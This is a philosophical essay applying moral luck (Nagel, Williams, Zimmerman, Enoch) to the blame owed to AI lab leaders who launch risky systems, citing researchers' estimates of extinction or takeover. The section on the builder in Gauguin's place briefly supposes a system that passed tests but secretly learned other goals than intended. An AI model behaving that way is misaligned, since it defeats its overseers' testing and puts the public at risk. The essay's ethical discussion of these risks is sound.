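# Moral luck and the judgment of those who build transformative AI

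## The question of whether results should change the blame

Moral luck is a problem in ethics that arises when the moral judgment a person deserves seems to depend on something they did not control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the problem its modern form in two articles of the 1970s, and the standard examples are mostly small in scale. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, both cars' brakes fail, and only one driver has a child in the way. The same problem arises on a much larger scale for AI builders (the leaders, researchers and companies that develop the most capable AI systems). Many of them are trying to produce transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, and some say it could kill everyone.

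In a hypothetical case, two laboratories, A and B, are each about to switch on a system more capable than any before it. Their leaders have read the same test results and taken the same precautions, and they have the same motives, a mix of hope for cures and hope for profit. Both sets of leaders put the chance of a disaster that kills a million people at one in ten, and both go ahead. A's system works, but B's kills a million people because of a flaw that, by chance, only B's system has and that no test available to either laboratory could have found. Do the leaders of B deserve more blame than the leaders of A?

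When the leaders decided, the expected toll was the same for both, a tenth of a million, or 100,000 deaths. The actual toll was zero for A and a million for B. The imagined disaster stops well short of extinction so that people survive to judge the leaders. The question is whether B's leaders deserve more blame than A's. A person who answers "no" may think that both sets of leaders did nothing wrong, or that both did something monstrous and A's were lucky that nobody died, while a person who answers "yes" may still think that A's leaders deserve a good deal of blame.

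### What builders say about the odds

The example is relevant because some real builders reportedly take the danger seriously. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Coxon gave no probability, and he was reporting what his colleagues believed. He also told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, according to the International Business Times article *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

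Nautilus, a science magazine, quoted two replies that estimated the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their builders intend) at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about a 50% chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He expected the deaths to be "mostly due to actions in the next few to 10 years", so the deaths themselves could come later.

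Hubinger and Irving are researchers, whereas the leaders of B in the example give the order. Real leaders have offered figures too. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, listed estimates for a catastrophic outcome of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and around 20% from Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, with no time span for either. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote in September that more senior employees are generally more concerned, as reported in the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Anthropic as a company was more guarded. In its August risk assessment, it rated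 the danger from its models as low, though with less confidence than before.

More recent estimates are no lower. On 23 October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), a tabloid account of a conference talk. The view of Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, is better documented. In the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano* on 16 November, he put the chance of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was speaking as a private citizen, and a takeover need not kill everyone. He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers went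 full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. For AI built as fast and as easily as possible, his estimate was about a coin flip, as Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. On Christiano's view, then, developers control a good part of the risk. The two-laboratories example gives A and B the same precautions, so they differ only in the part that nobody controlled.

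By contrast, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, sees little risk of human extinction. Forlini's (2026) article about him is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Scribner quotes him as calling any estimate a wild guess but doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If LeCun sincerely believes this and is wrong, he differs from the leaders of A and B, who expected a one-in-ten chance of disaster and went ahead anyway. Any fault of his would lie in how he formed the belief.

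The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the alarming talk could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching public listings. That suspicion fits a company better than Coxon, who had already left when he spoke. If Hall were right about some speakers, they would be blamed for misrepresenting their beliefs rather than for taking a known risk.

### The Control Principle and four kinds of luck

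According to the Control Principle, we may morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. A corollary is that if two people differ only in ways that neither controlled, we ought not to assess them differently. The leaders of A and B are defined to differ only in such ways, so on this view they deserve the same blame.

Some ordinary reactions support the principle. If someone steps on your toes and you learn that another person pushed her, you no longer feel the urge to blame her. Other reactions conflict with it. Suppose two people each shoot at an intended victim, and one victim survives only because he trips as the bullet arrives. Most of us blame the murderer more than the attempted murderer, although neither controlled the stumble. Moral luck exists if reactions of this second sort are correct, that is, if a person can deserve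 a moral judgment even though a significant part of what we judge depended on factors beyond their control.

Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, found four ways in which luck enters.

- Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out. A drunk driver swerves onto the pavement, and whether he kills anyone depends on whether anyone is walking there.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices a person faces. A man who served as an officer in a concentration camp might have harmed nobody had he lived in a Germany that the Nazis never ruled.
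- Constitutive luck is luck in one's temperament and inclinations. An envious man may congratulate his rivals warmly and still be unable to help his envy, and people condemn him for it.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does. The drunk driver's decision to take another glass had causes, and those causes had causes, back to before he was born. Nagel treats this as the old problem of free will.

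The two-laboratories example isolates resultant luck. Amodei described this kind of luck without naming it when he told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that "something will go wrong with someone's AI system. Hopefully not ours", which Scripps News repeated in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Real builders also differ in their circumstances. Coxon said that people at Anthropic feel bound to build superintelligence themselves because they believe no one else will do it responsibly. Someone who joined the field in a decade without rivals would not have faced that choice.

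The other three kinds of luck make the Control Principle harder to accept than it looks. If we ignore results because nobody fully controls them, the same reasoning threatens to rule out circumstances, then character, then the will itself, until the area of genuine agency shrinks, in Nagel's phrase, "to an extensionless point". Anyone who ignores results but still blames people for their choices needs a reason for stopping there, while anyone who rejects the principle needs another explanation of why the push excuses the woman who stepped on your toes. Nagel thought the problem had no solution.

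### Four judgments, and blame deserved or received

Two people can seem to disagree about B's leaders when they are judging different things. One may be judging the outcome. Nobody in the dispute over moral luck denies that a million deaths are a worse outcome than none, or that they would be just as bad if an earthquake had caused them.

Another may be asking whether switching on the system was wrong, which depends on what makes an action wrong. If wrongness depends on the risks that the leaders could foresee, A's and B's leaders did the same wrong or neither did any. If it depends on what actually happens, B's leaders may have acted wrongly and A's rightly, but B's leaders are not necessarily to blame. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a bottle that the factory mislabelled acts wrongly on this second theory, but her ignorance excuses her.

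A judgment of character is different again, because the leaders could be vain or careless with other people's lives without ever building anything. A's leaders and B's leaders have the same motives. If we suppose they also have the same temperaments, the result gives no reason to think worse of one group's character than the other's.

The question about A and B is about blameworthiness, which is how much blame a person deserves. According to Nagel, when we blame someone we are judging the person for what happened, not merely saying that it is bad that it happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that the Control Principle might hold for some forms of moral assessment and fail for others, so we cannot assume that a verdict on the outcome or the act also applies to the blame.

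The blame people deserve is also distinct from the blame they receive. B's leaders would face inquiries, lawsuits and the hatred of the bereaved, while A's might win prizes. Psychologists can test predictions about how people would react, but not whether those reactions would be fair. The two kinds of blame are easy to confuse because Nagel's definition of moral luck refers to how "we continue to treat" a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy narrows the definition to cases in which we treat the person correctly, and the philosophical dispute is over whether such treatment is correct. The law does not settle that dispute either. In the United States, murder carries a heavier penalty than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes for at least some offences.

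### Before and after the outcome

An assessment before the outcome considers only what the deciders knew or could have known: their evidence, motives, precautions and estimate of the risk. An assessment after the outcome also considers what then happened. The two differ mainly in the information the judge uses, so a historian fifty years later can still assess the launch "before the outcome" by ignoring the result.

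Before the outcome is known, A's leaders and B's leaders are equally blameworthy, because the example is set up that way. The dispute is over whether the outcome can make them more blameworthy. Nagel thought it could, because the outcome settles what a person has done, and he argued that such a verdict is more than an emotional reaction to the news. In his example, a parent realizes they have left the bath running with the baby in it. As they run upstairs, they already know that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if it has not. B's leaders could have made a similar pair of judgments just before the launch. Nagel extends the point to political gambles such as revolutions, where success or failure seems to change the verdict completely.

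Unlike A and B, real builders have no agreed estimate. They decide under deep uncertainty, where informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on which outcomes are possible. The estimates in Scribner's list range from LeCun's to the 99.99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, but they do not all refer to the same event. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, gave 10% to 20% and called all such numbers wild guesses. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

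Different definitions do not explain all of the spread. Harford describes a forecasting project, involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction would also kill a billion people, so the chance they give it by 2050 must be under 5% as well. Hubinger's figure is more than 10% by about 2036. Both cannot be right, and it is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter in time. Irving expects his own estimate to stay between 10% and 90% until humanity either makes it through or does not.

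Deep uncertainty makes real laboratories harder to compare than A and B. One group of leaders might put the risk at one in a hundred and another, with identical evidence, at one in three. It would then be unclear whether they had taken "the same risk". Anyone comparing them would have to ask how each group reached its figure, and how it responded to people who disagreed, before asking whether the result matters.

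## Decisions that seem to be justified only by success

Bernard Williams's main example of moral luck is a painter who leaves his family for the sake of his art and, like a real AI builder, has no reliable odds to go by. In the 1981 version of his essay *Moral Luck*, Williams calls the man Gauguin, after the French painter, but does not limit himself to the facts of the real Gauguin's life. He argues that only success can justify this man's choice. If the same is true of the leaders of an AI company, then nobody, including the leaders, can know on the day of a launch whether they are justified in going ahead.

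### What Gauguin knows when he leaves

Williams considers a Gauguin who knows and cares that his family has a claim on him, and sets aside one who feels no such claim and simply prefers another life. The first Gauguin expects his leaving to be grim for the people he leaves, but he goes because he believes that the other life will let him really be a painter. He does not know whether he has the gift, and he cannot find out by thinking harder, because the only evidence would be work he has not yet done.

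A moral theorist might try to write a rule that would justify Gauguin before he leaves. A rule that great artists may neglect their families does not help him, because he cannot yet tell whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would, in Williams's words, make "obstinacy and fatuous self-delusion" conditions of being justified. Williams thinks a rule for people who are *reasonably* convinced is if anything worse, and asks whether Gauguin should consult professors of art. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, can say that it was better that Gauguin left. For Williams this means roughly that it was better that it happened, which leaves open whether Gauguin was justified in deciding to leave.

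Any justification therefore has to come afterwards. Williams claims only that Gauguin has a basis for thinking he was justified if he succeeds, and has none if he fails. This is because Gauguin, looking back, will not judge his decision mainly by how well he deliberated. Most decisions belong to a series. An investor who thinks carefully and still loses money can stand by the way she decided, because she would decide the same way next time. If she was careless, she can resolve to do better. Gauguin's decision is not one of a series. If he succeeds, painting will give his life much of its meaning, and he cannot wish, all things considered, that he had stayed. If he fails, he will have given up his family for a worthless project, and his deepest regret will be that he went.

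### Failing as a painter and never getting to paint

Suppose an injury on the way to Tahiti stops Gauguin from ever painting again. His family has suffered for nothing, and he will never be able to say that he was right to go, but he has not learned that he was wrong either. Williams calls this luck extrinsic, because it comes from outside the project. Now suppose that he reaches Tahiti, paints for years and turns out to have no great gift. That failure is intrinsic, because it comes from his own lack of talent, and it shows that his decision was unjustified. What would prove him wrong, Williams writes, would "not just be that it failed, but that he failed".

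Intrinsic luck counts as luck because Gauguin does not choose how talented he is. It can also depend on other people who are part of the project. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son to live with Vronsky. If Vronsky killed himself, Williams would count it as an intrinsic failure, because her project is the relationship and Vronsky is half of it. If he died in an accident, it would be an extrinsic misfortune. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case that Williams does not discuss, in which an eccentric critic finds a way to make Gauguin's mediocre pictures move people. Presumably Gauguin would then be neither justified nor unjustified, because his success came from outside his project.

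### What success could give him

The obvious objection is that a decision is already justified or unjustified when someone makes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging Gauguin's decision by what he knew, such as whether he had shown any sign of talent and whether he had good reason to think his family was holding him back. Some philosophers think justification also depends on facts the person cannot know, but even they usually ask how likely a choice was to turn out well, rather than how it did turn out.

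Rosell, in *Un postimpressionista pels mars del sud*, makes a similar point with a Gauguin who has no evidence of talent but becomes a great painter anyway. It would be very odd to say that this man had been justified in expecting greatness. Rosell compares this case to the invasion of Iraq. If Iraq became a peaceful democracy, many Iraqis might be grateful, but their gratitude would not show that the decision to invade was justified. Rosell still thinks that what happens after a choice can matter to moral assessment, but objects that Williams moves too quickly from being glad of a result to approving of the decision.

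This seems right about whether the decision was reasonable, but it doesn't refute Williams's description of how Gauguin will see his own life. The remaining question is what kind of justification success could give him. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, considered six readings and found problems with all of them.

The simplest reading of Williams's Gauguin example, that the value of the paintings justifies the harm to the family, has two problems. It implies that it makes no difference whether a shipwreck or a lack of talent prevented the paintings, but Williams thinks it makes a great deal of difference. It also doesn't cover Anna Karenina, whose happiness with Vronsky would have given the world nothing. Perhaps Gauguin's justification is instead that he fulfils himself, but a contented bad painter could do that too, without any luck.

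Lang also considers whether Gauguin's choice might be justified by his not regretting it, but people can be free of regret about bad decisions. Lang borrows an example from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, in which a fourteen-year-old girl has a child who grows up in hard circumstances because she is so young. If she comes to love the child, she will be unable to regret having had him. Her lack of regret was predictable, but it does not make having him the right decision at the time.

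The most refined reading Lang finds in the text is that success changes the standpoint from which Gauguin judges, so that both his goal and the way he pursued it now look justified to him. Lang replies that outlooks can also change for the worse. A failed painter might persuade himself, without trying to, that the quest was what mattered all along. And a defender of ordinary morality can say that Gauguin has merely stopped caring about morality as he used to, and is still bound by it.

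The same reply would apply to the leader of a successful AI company. She would look back on the launch from a life it had made, with wealth, admiration and perhaps letters from people cured by her system's medicines. She would be unlikely to regret it, so her lack of regret would be very weak evidence that she should have gone ahead.

Lang thinks Williams is not obviously taking part in the debate about cases like laboratories A and B, where both parties are open to blame and the dispute is over how much. Williams is asking whether success can make a person partly immune to moral criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) connects the Gauguin example more directly to praise and blame, saying that we condemn a Gauguin who fails for making a mess of several lives, and tell the one who succeeds, a little grudgingly, "well done". Nagel objected that if success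 settles how Gauguin feels about his choice but does not let him justify himself to others, his feelings need not be moral ones.

In a postscript from the 1990s, Williams changed his vocabulary to clarify what he was criticizing. He reserved "morality" for one system of ideas, which resists luck and expresses its conclusions as obligations. He used "ethics" for any scheme that regulates how people treat one another through informal sanctions and internalized dispositions. Gauguin's success is a difficulty for morality in this narrow sense, but not necessarily for ethics, which can allow for luck.

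This wider ethics may not be kinder to a builder. Queloz (2022), in *A Shelter from Luck*, shows that Williams wanted to keep much of morality in a less demanding form. Williams thought that any society needs some idea of obligation, because people everywhere have to be able to rely on others not to kill or assault them. Endangering strangers' lives violates that basic idea, even if we reject the more elaborate system built on it. Williams also could not see what comfort a person who was hated and despised could take in hearing that the hatred was not "moral" (quoted by Lang).

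### Revolutions and the Munich agreement

Nagel's own cases of decision under uncertainty are mostly political, which makes them more like the decisions AI builders face. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian rebels, persuaded the troops under their command to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I. Nagel writes that they would be heroes if they had overthrown him and set up a constitutional government, but because they failed, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments their troops suffered. He adds that if the American Revolution had ended in a bloody defeat and harsher rule, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots.

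Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, signed the Munich agreement of 1938, which let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but Nagel thinks his action would not have been the great moral disaster it became.

The result matters differently in each case. Whether the Decembrists are heroes depends on it. Defeat would have given the American leaders something to blame themselves for, but it would not have made their attempt less noble. No later event could have cancelled Chamberlain's betrayal of the Czechs, which was complete once he had signed. Part of what an AI company's leaders do may likewise be complete at launch, in which case the success of their gamble would not cancel it.

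Like the parent running upstairs to the bath, a Decembrist could have worked out both verdicts in advance. If the rebels won, the result would justify them; if they lost, they would have brought suffering on their men in vain. Anyone else could have made the same judgment. The outcome determines which verdict applies, but the standard of judgment does not change. Nagel differs here from Williams, whose Gauguin judges from a standpoint that his success helps to create. On Nagel's account, a founder who has succeeded has no better standpoint for judging the decision than a stranger had beforehand.

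This answers the charge that we change our standards to fit the outcome, but it does not show that the conditional is true. Someone who accepts the Control Principle can also state a verdict in advance, namely that the Decembrists will deserve the same judgment whether they win or lose. Nagel himself allowed that it seems rational to set aside whatever happened after the choice and judge the decision by the probabilities.

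He also applied the conditional to Gauguin. If Gauguin's later judgment of himself were a moral one, it would have to be true beforehand that becoming a great painter would justify him and that failing would make his leaving unforgivable. Before their launch, B's leaders could likewise say, "If it works, success will justify us, and if it kills a million people, what we did will be unforgivable." Most people would accept the claim about failure, but the claim that success would justify the launch needs an argument.

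### The builder in Gauguin's place

Suppose the leader of an AI company launches a powerful system and its safety method fails. The company had trained the system to do what people intended, and the tests looked good, but the system had learned something else. On any natural description this is intrinsic failure, because the leader staked other people's lives on her company's ability to control what it built, and it could not. The flaw in B's system is intrinsic too. No test could have found it, but Gauguin could not have tested in advance how good a painter he would become either. So if Williams's account carries over, B's leaders were unjustified, while A's have at least a basis for thinking they were justified, although the two cases differ in nothing the leaders controlled.

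Theft and war look extrinsic because the safety method may never get a proper test if a foreign government steals the model and uses it as a weapon, or if a war destroys the company's data centres. But this depends largely on what the project was. A company that undertook to keep its model out of the wrong hands has failed at part of its own project if the model is stolen.

Other leaders and researchers build because they think someone less responsible will otherwise get there first, as Jacob Coxon said of people at Anthropic. Their project depends on their rivals much as Anna's depends on Vronsky. If their progress provokes a rival into hurrying, and the rival's system kills people, the failure is intrinsic to their project, even if their own system never harms anyone. A leader who describes her project only after a disaster can make almost any failure look extrinsic. To tell which kind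 of failure it was, we would need to know what aim she stated before the launch.

Even when a failure really is extrinsic, the distinction helps the leader less than it helps Gauguin. If an injury had ended Gauguin's project, he would have harmed his family no more than if he had succeeded. If thieves use the leader's model to kill a million people, she may be able to say that nobody refuted her safety method, but the deaths still followed from her decision to build something so dangerous. Williams drew the distinction to explain how people can think about their own lives, not to determine what they owe to people who die because of their decisions.

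### The people who never agreed

Gauguin's family is certain to suffer, whether or not his art succeeds, but the main harm an AI builder risks may never happen. If A's system works, nobody dies, so A's leaders may seem better placed than Gauguin, who must answer to the family he abandoned even if he succeeds.

A shorter example in Williams's essay fits them better. A trustee who looks after money for young children may not gamble with it, even if the children would get all the winnings, though she would be entitled to take the same risk with her own money. Williams says that if she gambles with the children's money and wins, her success does not even begin to remove the objection. The people whom A's leaders put at risk are in the children's position. Their complaint is that someone risked their lives without their consent, and a successful launch does not weaken that complaint.

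The builder's best answer comes from politics. Revolutionaries endanger many people who never agreed to a revolution, and hardly anyone thinks that Washington needed each colonist's permission. Williams says that we can approve of a politician's choice and its outcome while admitting a "moral cost". People the politician cheated or injured may go on rejecting a justification that the rest of us properly accept, just as Gauguin's family may go on complaining after he succeeds. So complaints that continue after the builder succeeds do not prove that the builder was wrong.

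She can add that the trustee example assumes the money is safe if nobody touches it. If the bank is about to fail, leaving the money there is a gamble too. Similarly, a leader who sincerely believes that others will build the same system with less care thinks that holding back also puts humanity at risk.

This answer rests partly on a claim about necessity. Rosell raises the relevant doubt when he asks why Gauguin had to go to the South Seas. Gauguin could have tried to paint at home. The leader likewise has to explain why her company had to build this system and why it could not have waited. If Paul Christiano is right that precautions reduce the risk considerably, she cannot excuse building it quickly by saying that someone would have done it anyway.

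The comparison with politics has its own weaknesses. Williams notes that what justifies a politician depends partly on the system of government we want and the people we want working within it. No public chose the leaders of AI companies to make this decision. His argument also relies on a "rest of us" who can accept the justification from outside, but nobody is outside a gamble that puts everyone at risk. After a success, many people would forgive the builders, and some would be delighted, perhaps most of all the patients cured by the new system, but none of them could give up a complaint on someone else's behalf.

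### How much risk is too much

Nagel thinks some acts are too bad or too dangerous for any outcome to justify. He offers no figure or test for finding the limit.

A sizeable chance of extinction looks like the clearest possible case. A failed revolution may kill thousands, but extinction would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people, so a 10% chance of it means an expected 800 million deaths. Evan Hubinger puts the chance above 10%. If a leader believed such a figure and went ahead for profit or fame, it is hard to think of a risk that would exceed Nagel's limit if hers did not.

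The builder's best defence is that whether an act is too risky depends on the alternatives. Suppose a leader puts the chance of extinction at 30% if her company doesn't build AI and at 10% if it builds carefully. A flat ban on taking 10% risks would forbid the safer choice. Surgeons perform operations that kill one patient in ten if the disease would otherwise kill most of them. A sensible limit would therefore have to apply to the risk that an act adds.

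This defence is sound if her numbers are right, but it depends almost entirely on the 30%. That figure is a forecast of what other companies will do, and their leaders can make the same forecast about her. If they all stay in because each expects the others to, together they create much of the danger that each cites as a reason for staying. The comparison with a surgeon is also imperfect, because a surgeon normally asks for the patient's consent.

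It is hard to say where the limit lies, because the rules that failed in Gauguin's case also fail for AI. A rule that lets leaders go ahead whenever they are convinced that their system is safe favours those with the fewest doubts. Yann LeCun, who sees little risk of extinction, could go ahead, while a more worried leader with the same evidence would have to stop. Requiring leaders to be "reasonably convinced" works better for AI than it did for art. Williams found it absurd that Gauguin should consult professors of art, but outside engineers can at least test a safety method on existing systems, even if the next system may behave differently.

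Nagel claims that anyone can make the conditional judgment as easily as the agent, which is a further reason not to let the builder set the limit. Another reason is that outsiders would die if she were wrong. But outsiders disagree about the risk, and Nagel's account provides no way to decide which of them to believe.

Suppose we settled the matter anyway and found that even the one-in-ten chance of a million deaths in the two-laboratories example was too high. The leaders of both laboratories would then have acted wrongly, however many people A's system cured. Nagel could still say that B's leaders were more to blame, because a million people died. The limit on risk rules out success as a justification, but someone who thinks that A's and B's leaders deserve exactly the same blame has to argue separately that the deaths add nothing to it.

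## The case that results do not change blameworthiness

The usual argument that the deaths add nothing to the blame starts from the Control Principle. Applied to laboratories A and B, it runs as follows:

1. We may morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control.
2. So if two people differ only in ways that neither controlled, neither deserves more blame than the other.
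3. The leaders of A and the leaders of B had the same evidence and motives, took the same precautions and made the same decision.
4. The only other difference between them is that B's system had a hidden flaw and killed a million people, and neither group controlled that difference.
5. So B's leaders deserve no more blame than A's.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject line 1, 3 or 4, or deny that line 2 follows from line 1.

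Line 3 is true by stipulation, but real companies would almost never satisfy it. One will have tested for longer than the other, or ignored a warning, and its leaders may deserve more or less blame for that. If the argument is sound, any difference in the leaders' blameworthiness must come from something other than the result. The argument can't show that the leaders of any two actual companies are equally blameworthy.

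Line 4 requires only that the difference between the two groups was outside their control. One objection is that B's leaders did control whether people died, since they could have left the system switched off. But A's leaders could have done the same. Both groups had the power to rule out a disaster at their own laboratory and chose not to use it, so the difference between them was still outside their control.

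The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the Control Principle with an example of two drivers who take every precaution and obey every rule of the road. A dog runs in front of one car and dies. We expect that driver to feel worse than the other, but we are reluctant to say she deserves more blame.

In *Moral Principles*, Nyman raises a problem for the principle as worded. Nobody controls the moral principles that determine what is blameworthy, but those principles clearly affect how much blame people deserve. So at least one thing outside our control affects blame, and people who deny moral luck need to explain why results don't.

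One possible explanation is that moral principles are the same for everybody, so they can't make B's leaders more blameworthy than A's unless the two groups differ in a way the principles treat as relevant. Line 2 might therefore hold even if line 1 is too broad, but it would then need separate support. The most natural support is fairness, since the flaw could just as easily have been in A's system. A defender of moral luck will answer that having caused a million deaths is a difference that moral principles should treat as relevant. Neither side can settle this disagreement by restating the Control Principle.

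### Responsible for more, but not more blameworthy

B's leaders are responsible for a million deaths, and A's leaders are responsible for none. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman accepts this but denies that it makes B's leaders more blameworthy. He separates the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy the person is). Luck can affect scope, since a gunman who hits his target is responsible for a death and one who misses is not. But Zimmerman applies the Control Principle to degree, so he holds that the two gunmen are equally blameworthy.

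"B's leaders are more responsible" can mean that they are responsible for more things or that they deserve more blame, and the first doesn't entail the second. Similarly, a man who owes ten dollars to each of three friends has more creditors than a man who owes thirty dollars to one, but they owe the same amount. People with more creditors often do owe more, though, so Zimmerman still needs the Control Principle to show that blameworthiness stays the same when the scope of responsibility grows.

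Swenson, in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, also holds that luck can change the scope of responsibility but not its degree. Matt Talbert reaches the same conclusion about blame but starts from puzzles about causation.

Even if scope never affects how much blame a person deserves, it can affect what they owe afterward. B's leaders, unlike A's, owe the bereaved an explanation. Scope also distinguishes a million deaths that somebody has to answer for from a million deaths in an earthquake.

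Huzeyfe Demirtas, a philosopher at Harvard, rejects this division altogether. In *Responsibility for Consequences and the AI Responsibility Gap with Huzeyfe Demirtas*, Cyr and Flummer list his paper subtitled "A Farewell to Responsibility for Consequences" among the readings for their podcast interview with him. Adam Smith expressed an earlier form of the idea in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to "the intention or affection of the heart". Smith also noticed that people don't judge each other this way.

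It is hard to deny that people are responsible for consequences, because we would then have to tell parents whose children died that B's leaders were responsible for a reckless launch but not for the deaths. Zimmerman can hold B's leaders responsible for the deaths and still say that A's leaders deserve as much blame, so his version seems preferable unless the distinction between the scope and degree of responsibility turns out to be incoherent.

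### The coach and the last shot

David Enoch, a philosopher of law and ethics, supports equal blame by comparing it with a judgment we make easily. Suppose a basketball coach has to choose who will take the final shot of a tied game, and one player makes such shots half the time while another makes them 40% of the time. She chooses well if she picks the better shooter, even if he misses, and badly if she picks the worse one on a whim, even if he scores. We judge her choice by the odds she had when she made it.

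Enoch first uses the coach to show that an evaluation can coherently ignore results. He then argues that we have reason to want moral evaluations of this kind, because we care about what people will do next. How well someone decided is a better guide to her future decisions than how one decision happened to turn out.

Suppose A's leaders keep launching new systems, each with the same independent one-in-ten risk of disaster. They have about a 53% chance of getting through six launches safely and about a 48% chance of getting through seven, so a disaster by the seventh launch is more likely than not. Someone could see this coming by looking at how the leaders made the decision, but not by judging them on their first success.

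But predicting what someone will do is different from judging what they deserve. Someone who unknowingly carries an infectious disease may be very dangerous without deserving any blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people do use past results to predict behaviour, whether or not they should, and that Mitchell Berman's account of what blame is for gives results a larger role.

The comparison with the coach can be defended without the point about prediction. Its defenders can ask why moral judgment should depend on results if judgments of rationality don't. Williams would deny that judgments of rationality are always independent of results, and could point out that Gauguin's choice, unlike the coach's, isn't one of a series. Still, the launches at A and B resemble the coach's choice in one important respect, since the leaders had an estimate of the odds and used it to decide. Real builders,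 who can't agree on the odds, are somewhere between the coach and Gauguin.

Losing a basketball game is also different from killing people. The coach's players have agreed to play, and her decision serves an aim they share. The people killed by B's system have a complaint against its leaders, and it seems stronger than the complaint of people who were merely put at risk. Someone on Enoch's side can agree that the victims suffered a worse harm and that B's company owes them more. But he has to deny that B's leaders therefore treated them with less regard than A's leaders treated the people they put at risk.

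### Why B's leaders seem worse

If the two groups are equally blameworthy, we need to explain why so many people would blame B's leaders more. One explanation is that results are evidence of intention and care. We can rarely observe how determined a gunman was or how fully he had planned the killing, so we infer both partly from whether he succeeded. Similarly, a disaster at a laboratory is some evidence that its leaders were careless.

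A disaster can be quite strong evidence that a laboratory was careless. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful and run a 2% risk of disaster at each launch, the other half are careless and run an 18% risk, and outsiders can't tell them apart. In 1,000 launches by each group, we should expect 20 disasters from the careful laboratories and 180 from the careless ones. A disaster therefore raises the chance that the laboratory was careless from 50% to 90% (180 out of 200), which gives outsiders good reason to think much worse of it. A single success gives them little reason to think better of it, because the chance falls only to about 46% (820 out of 1,800).

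None of this applies to A and B, because we already know that they were equally careful. But people who are used to treating results as evidence may keep doing so when they no longer need to. They may also find it hard to accept the stipulation, and suspect that the leaders should have tried harder even after reading that no available test could have found B's flaw. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery give this explanation some support.

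Another explanation is that people mistake legal differences for moral ones. Courts may punish completed crimes more heavily than attempts for reasons unrelated to what offenders deserve, such as the need to balance deterrence against privacy. American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, also treats a negligent person who injures someone differently from one who does no harm. If we assume that the law reflects what people deserve, we will read a moral difference into these rules.

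This explanation seems weaker. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether results should affect punishment, and lawmakers may have imposed heavier penalties for completed crimes partly because they already thought those crimes were worse. The bereaved could hate B's leaders without knowing anything about the law.

### What a builder would still owe

Causing a death plausibly changes what a person should feel and do without changing how much blame she deserves. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which bystanders can't feel because they didn't cause the death, and which often makes a person want to make amends. People will try to console the driver by telling him that he couldn't have prevented the accident. But if he felt no such regret and just said that he had done everything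 he could, we would think much less of him.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a reply from Brian Rosebury, who points out that a driver can almost never be sure he did everything he could. Perhaps he could have driven a little more slowly or had his brakes checked more recently. On this view, the driver's special regret is reasonable because he might have been at fault.

That is at most part of it. Suppose an investigator proved to the driver that nothing he could have done would have saved the child. The driver would be relieved, but he would probably still want to speak to the child's parents, and it would be strange to call this irrational.

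B's leaders are not as innocent as the lorry driver, because they knew they were taking a one-in-ten risk with a million lives. If that was wrong, the leaders of both A and B should feel equally guilty about it. But only B's leaders have reason to feel agent-regret about the deaths. Someone who sees that B's leaders ought to feel worse could easily conclude that they are more to blame, when they ought to feel worse only because of the agent-regret.

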